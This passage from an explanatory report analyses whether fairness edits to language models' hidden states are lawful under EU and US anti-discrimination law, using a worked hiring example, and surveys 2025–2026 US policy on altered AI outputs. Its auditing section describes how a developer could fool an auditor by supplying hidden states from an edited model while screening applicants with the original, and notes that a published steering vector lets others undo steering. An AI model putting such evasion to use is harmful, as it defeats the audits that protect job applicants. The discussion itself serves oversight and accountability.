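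Under EU law, repair by rank could count as direct discrimination, for the same reason it could count as disparate treatment in the United States. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics.

EU law allows limited "positive action" for disadvantaged groups. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because employers also had to consider each candidate individually. Repair applies a formula automatically, so it would be hard to defend as positive action.

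*The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that many fairness methods should not have to meet this standard, because they prevent discrimination instead of favoring a group. On this view, an unrepaired program trained on biased records is not a neutral starting point. The argument is strongest when the employer can show that a column is biased. If a test measures a relevant skill equally well for everyone, changing its scores by group is harder to describe as preventing discrimination.

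The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses an earlier problem, the need for sensitive data to fit a repair. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on a list of characteristics that includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include programs that screen job applicants, use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

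The article permits the use of data but doesn't authorize treating applicants differently, so it doesn't settle whether repair is direct discrimination. The duty to delete the data is also hard to reconcile with repair by rank, because an employer that repairs scores for ethnic origin needs to know the ethnic origin of every new applicant and so never stops needing the sensitive data.

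## What the legal arguments mean for an edited model

Unlike repair by rank, an edit to a language model may need group labels only to calculate its formula, not to run. Such an edit is easier to reconcile with the EU's duty to delete sensitive data, although the developer would need new labels to retest the model after an update.

It is tempting to conclude that an edit is lawful if it uses race only in fitting. Three cases test that idea.

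| Case | Protected attribute used in fitting | Used in running | Does it change anyone's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model with a separate map for applicants it infers to be Black | Race | Inferred race | Yes |
| The same model with one fixed projection for everyone | Race | None | Depends on the texts used for fitting |
| A chatbot steered away from toxic text | None | None | Not directly |

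None of the court decisions described above concerned hidden states, so applying them to a model whose hidden states have been edited is an inference, even where the legal rule is settled.

### Fitting the edit to a hiring model

Suppose a hiring model reduces each résumé to the applicant's years of experience and a race signal, which is 1 if the name suggests a Black applicant and −1 if it suggests a white one. The model's score is years of experience plus twice the race signal, so it favors Black applicants, as several models did in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Half of the employer's past applicants are Black, and they average 8 years of experience, compared with 6 for the white applicants.

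The developer could edit the two numbers in at least three ways.

- *A map for inferred race.* A detector labels applicants by the signal, and the edit shifts everyone labeled Black by the difference of means. This subtracts 2 from both numbers.
- *A projection fitted on past applicants.* LEACE equalizes the group averages with one formula for everyone. Here the formula subtracts the signal from both numbers.
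- *A projection fitted on matched texts.* The developer fits LEACE on pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The formula then sets the signal to 0 and leaves experience alone.

| Edit | Score, Black applicant with 7 years | Score, white applicant with 7 years | Average, Black | Average, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Map for inferred race | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Projection, past applicants | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
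| Projection, matched texts | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The map and the projection fitted on past applicants both equalize the average scores, but each gives a white applicant 2 points more than a Black applicant with the same experience. This projection has no race detector, yet its formula subtracts a year of experience from every Black applicant and adds a year to every white one. The projection fitted on matched texts gives applicants with the same experience the same score, and the remaining gap between the average scores comes entirely from differences in experience.

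### The two hiring cases

The law is settled on two points. An employer may not treat applicants differently because of race, even for a good purpose, unless a narrow exception applies. The 1991 ban also forbids adjusting scores on employment-related tests based on race.

The employer could reply that its program never received anyone's race, only a guess based on the résumé. Lipton and colleagues' argument about hidden proxies counters this reply, and it applies equally to the projection fitted on past applicants. Kim's defense of removing bias for future applicants applies better to the projection fitted on matched texts.

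*Inference.* Applying the map for an applicant's inferred race is probably disparate treatment. Detection errors make the employer's position worse, since a white applicant mislabeled as Black would also lose two years of experience. It is less clear whether the 1991 ban applies, because a model's processing of a résumé may not count as a test, and the edit changes a hidden state, which is not yet a result.

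For a fixed projection, the closest precedent is *Hayden*, in which the court accepted a race-conscious choice of scoring rule that applied to everyone. The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, does not accept neutral steps meant to change the racial balance. Under its view, the choice of fitting data could become evidence of purpose, because fitting the projection on past applicants makes the groups' averages equal, whereas fitting it on matched texts removes the name's influence on the model, whatever averages result.

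The matched-text projection is therefore the easiest to defend against a claim of disparate treatment. It could still leave a disparate impact on white applicants in this example, and the employer would then have to show that experience matters for the job. Real hidden states are also more complex than the two numbers used here. Pairs of résumés that differ only in the name might miss other clues to race, such as a college, so the developer would have to test for those separately.

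### The chatbot

Steering a chatbot away from toxic text uses labels for toxicity. Neither fitting the edit nor running the edited model requires knowing anyone's race or sex, so the law on disparate treatment in hiring has little bearing on it.

A protected attribute could still enter through the labels. If raters marked harmless comments in African-American English as toxic more often than similar comments in Standard American English, the steering vector would point partly away from the dialect, and its speakers might get worse answers. This would resemble disparate impact, but the main US laws on disparate impact cover areas such as jobs, housing and lending, not conversation in general. Those laws could apply if a company used the same chatbot to interview job applicants.

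### What an auditor has to take on trust

Feldman and colleagues assume that Bob, the auditor, can see the data but not Alice's algorithm. They also assume that Alice means well and is not lying about whether she uses the protected attribute. They concede that a lying Alice might be more plausible, but she would be much harder to detect.

The method's certification step doesn't depend on Alice's intentions, because it covers any program that uses only the columns Bob has tested. The repair step does assume good faith, since Alice must give her program only the repaired columns. She can keep her algorithm secret because Bob certifies outcomes without examining the process behind them.

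Editing the algorithm upsets this division of labor, because the data Bob needs now exist only inside the program he can't see. Alice could send him a table of edited hidden states, and he could train probes on it. But he would have to trust that the states came from the model she uses on applicants, that the edit is switched on for every applicant, and that no other position or layer still carries the signal. If Alice wanted to cheat, she could send states from the edited model and screen applicants with the original.

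Bob can learn a good deal from outside by submitting résumés that differ only in the name. If about half of applicants get interviews, 20,000 résumés per group make a one-percentage-point gap equal to two standard errors, and matched pairs usually require fewer. In the example above, this test would expose the gap left by the map and by the projection fitted on past applicants. But it covers only the clues and prompts that Bob tries. Karvonen and Marks found gaps with realistic prompts that did not appear with simple ones.

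For others to check the edit itself, a developer would have to disclose at least the following:

- the formula, the layers and positions it changes, its strength, and whether a detector decides who receives it
- the texts and labels used for fitting, since two projections of the same form can treat applicants very differently
- access to the model with and without the edit, so that an auditor can tell what the edit changed
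- a way to record hidden states from the model in use
- results for each group, including interview rates and tests of general ability
- an identifier for the tested version, with new results after every update

The edit is small compared with the model's billions of weights. In a model with 40 layers and 4,000 entries per hidden state, one direction per layer comes to 160,000 numbers. An auditor can't interpret these numbers without the hidden states they apply to, so publishing them is useful only if the auditor can run the model. Publishing the chatbot's steering vector would also help anyone with a copy of the model undo the steering.

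### Federal policy on altered outputs

Since 2025 the US government has also questioned whether developers should alter a model's outputs for the sake of fairness at all. The first order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 23, 2025), requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

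The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI and cites, among other examples, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It defines DEI to include manipulating racial representation in outputs and the concept of unconscious bias, but also discrimination by race or sex. An edit that equalized interview rates might therefore violate the order, while an edit that stopped a model from favoring Black applicants might help a vendor comply.

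The order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), specifications or evaluations, and it directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. These documents could show an edit's purpose, but an auditor could not use them to check whether the edit works.

The second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 11, 2025), targets state AI laws. It warns that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and sought to deny some federal broadband money to states with laws it considers "onerous". It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection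 law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

As a result, the FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument in four steps.

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers.
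2. A company that deliberately steers outputs toward some other goal without disclosing it may be deceiving those consumers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.
3. Complying with a state law is no excuse for deception.
4. Federal law may therefore override a state law that requires such steering.

A company can avoid deception by disclosing that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones consumers would expect. The proposal's opening, as reposted by Compliance Alliance (2026), requires the company to make this clear, so a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Ordinary factual errors don't count as deception, although understating how often they occur might.

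According to *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, a critical account by the advocacy group Free Press, the FTC also announced in August 2026 that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims, which concern unequal effects.

### Colorado and the courts

Colorado changed its law before the FTC published its proposal. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced the act on May 14, 2026, with compliance due from January 1, 2027. According to the news service Stateline, the legislature removed the anti-discrimination provision that federal officials had objected to. The new law focuses on technology used for "consequential decisions". Arnold & Porter explain that the FTC still objects because an AI company might be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way.

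xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the original act in April, with the Justice Department's support. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended and the case was continuing, while the state attorney general planned a hearing on detailed rules for October 26.

A separate xAI lawsuit concerns whether a state may restrict what a model produces. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images from ordinary photographs. In September a federal court refused to block the ban while the case continued, and xAI appealed. The court refused mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, so the ruling gives little indication of how courts would treat an edit for fairness.

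### The case against the FTC's proposal

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC not to adopt the statement. They argue that AI outputs are never neutral, because developers shape them through the choice of data, training and later adjustments. They see correcting unlawful bias as an ordinary part of making a product that works. They add that consumers expect products to comply with the law, and that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law. The FTC concedes that its governing statute does not expressly do so.

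Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object mainly on free speech grounds. They argue that there is no "unaltered" model to return to, since even making a model answer questions requires developers to choose which responses to reward. They say accuracy has a clear meaning for a medical classifier with known diagnoses, but is harder to define for judging job applicants and makes no sense for a language model's behavior as a whole. They regard developers' choices as protected expression, much like a newspaper's editorial decisions. They accept that the government may choose which models it buys, but deny that it may impose the same preferences on private companies. Otherwise, a future FTC could use the same power against models because it disliked their answers about vaccines or the climate.

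The proposal also has partial defenders. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues goals they would not expect, but thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual approach. *Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, credits the FTC with drawing attention to free-speech problems in state AI laws.

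### Accuracy in the three cases

The attorneys general go too far when they write that changes made to comply with the law do not reduce accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's limit shows that equal selection rates can force errors, and Karvonen and Marks's edit made one model worse at general knowledge. But the federal position is also too simple if it means that the original output is the truthful one. Suppose experience alone predicts performance in the hiring example. The unedited model then overrates Black applicants and underrates white ones, and the projection fitted on matched texts makes its scores more accurate. The other two edits distort the comparison between Black and white applicants in the opposite direction.

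A developer would face the greatest risk under the FTC's theory if it sold the hiring model as a way to find the best candidates but silently equalized average scores. Disclosing that the model adjusts scores by race might satisfy the FTC, but it would also give a rejected applicant evidence of disparate treatment. A developer that used the matched-text projection could truthfully say that the model is designed to ignore race. Arnold & Porter consider it unclear whether a general statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

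The chatbot is probably at less risk, because most users don't expect a chatbot to insult them. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC doesn't object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, but most insults are legal, so this position doesn't clearly cover them. Side effects, such as the shift in political views that *SteeringSafety* found, are harder to handle through disclosure. The FTC's theory concerns deliberate steering, so an accidental shift may fall outside it. A developer who discovers such a shift and leaves it in place, however, would find it harder to argue that it was accidental.
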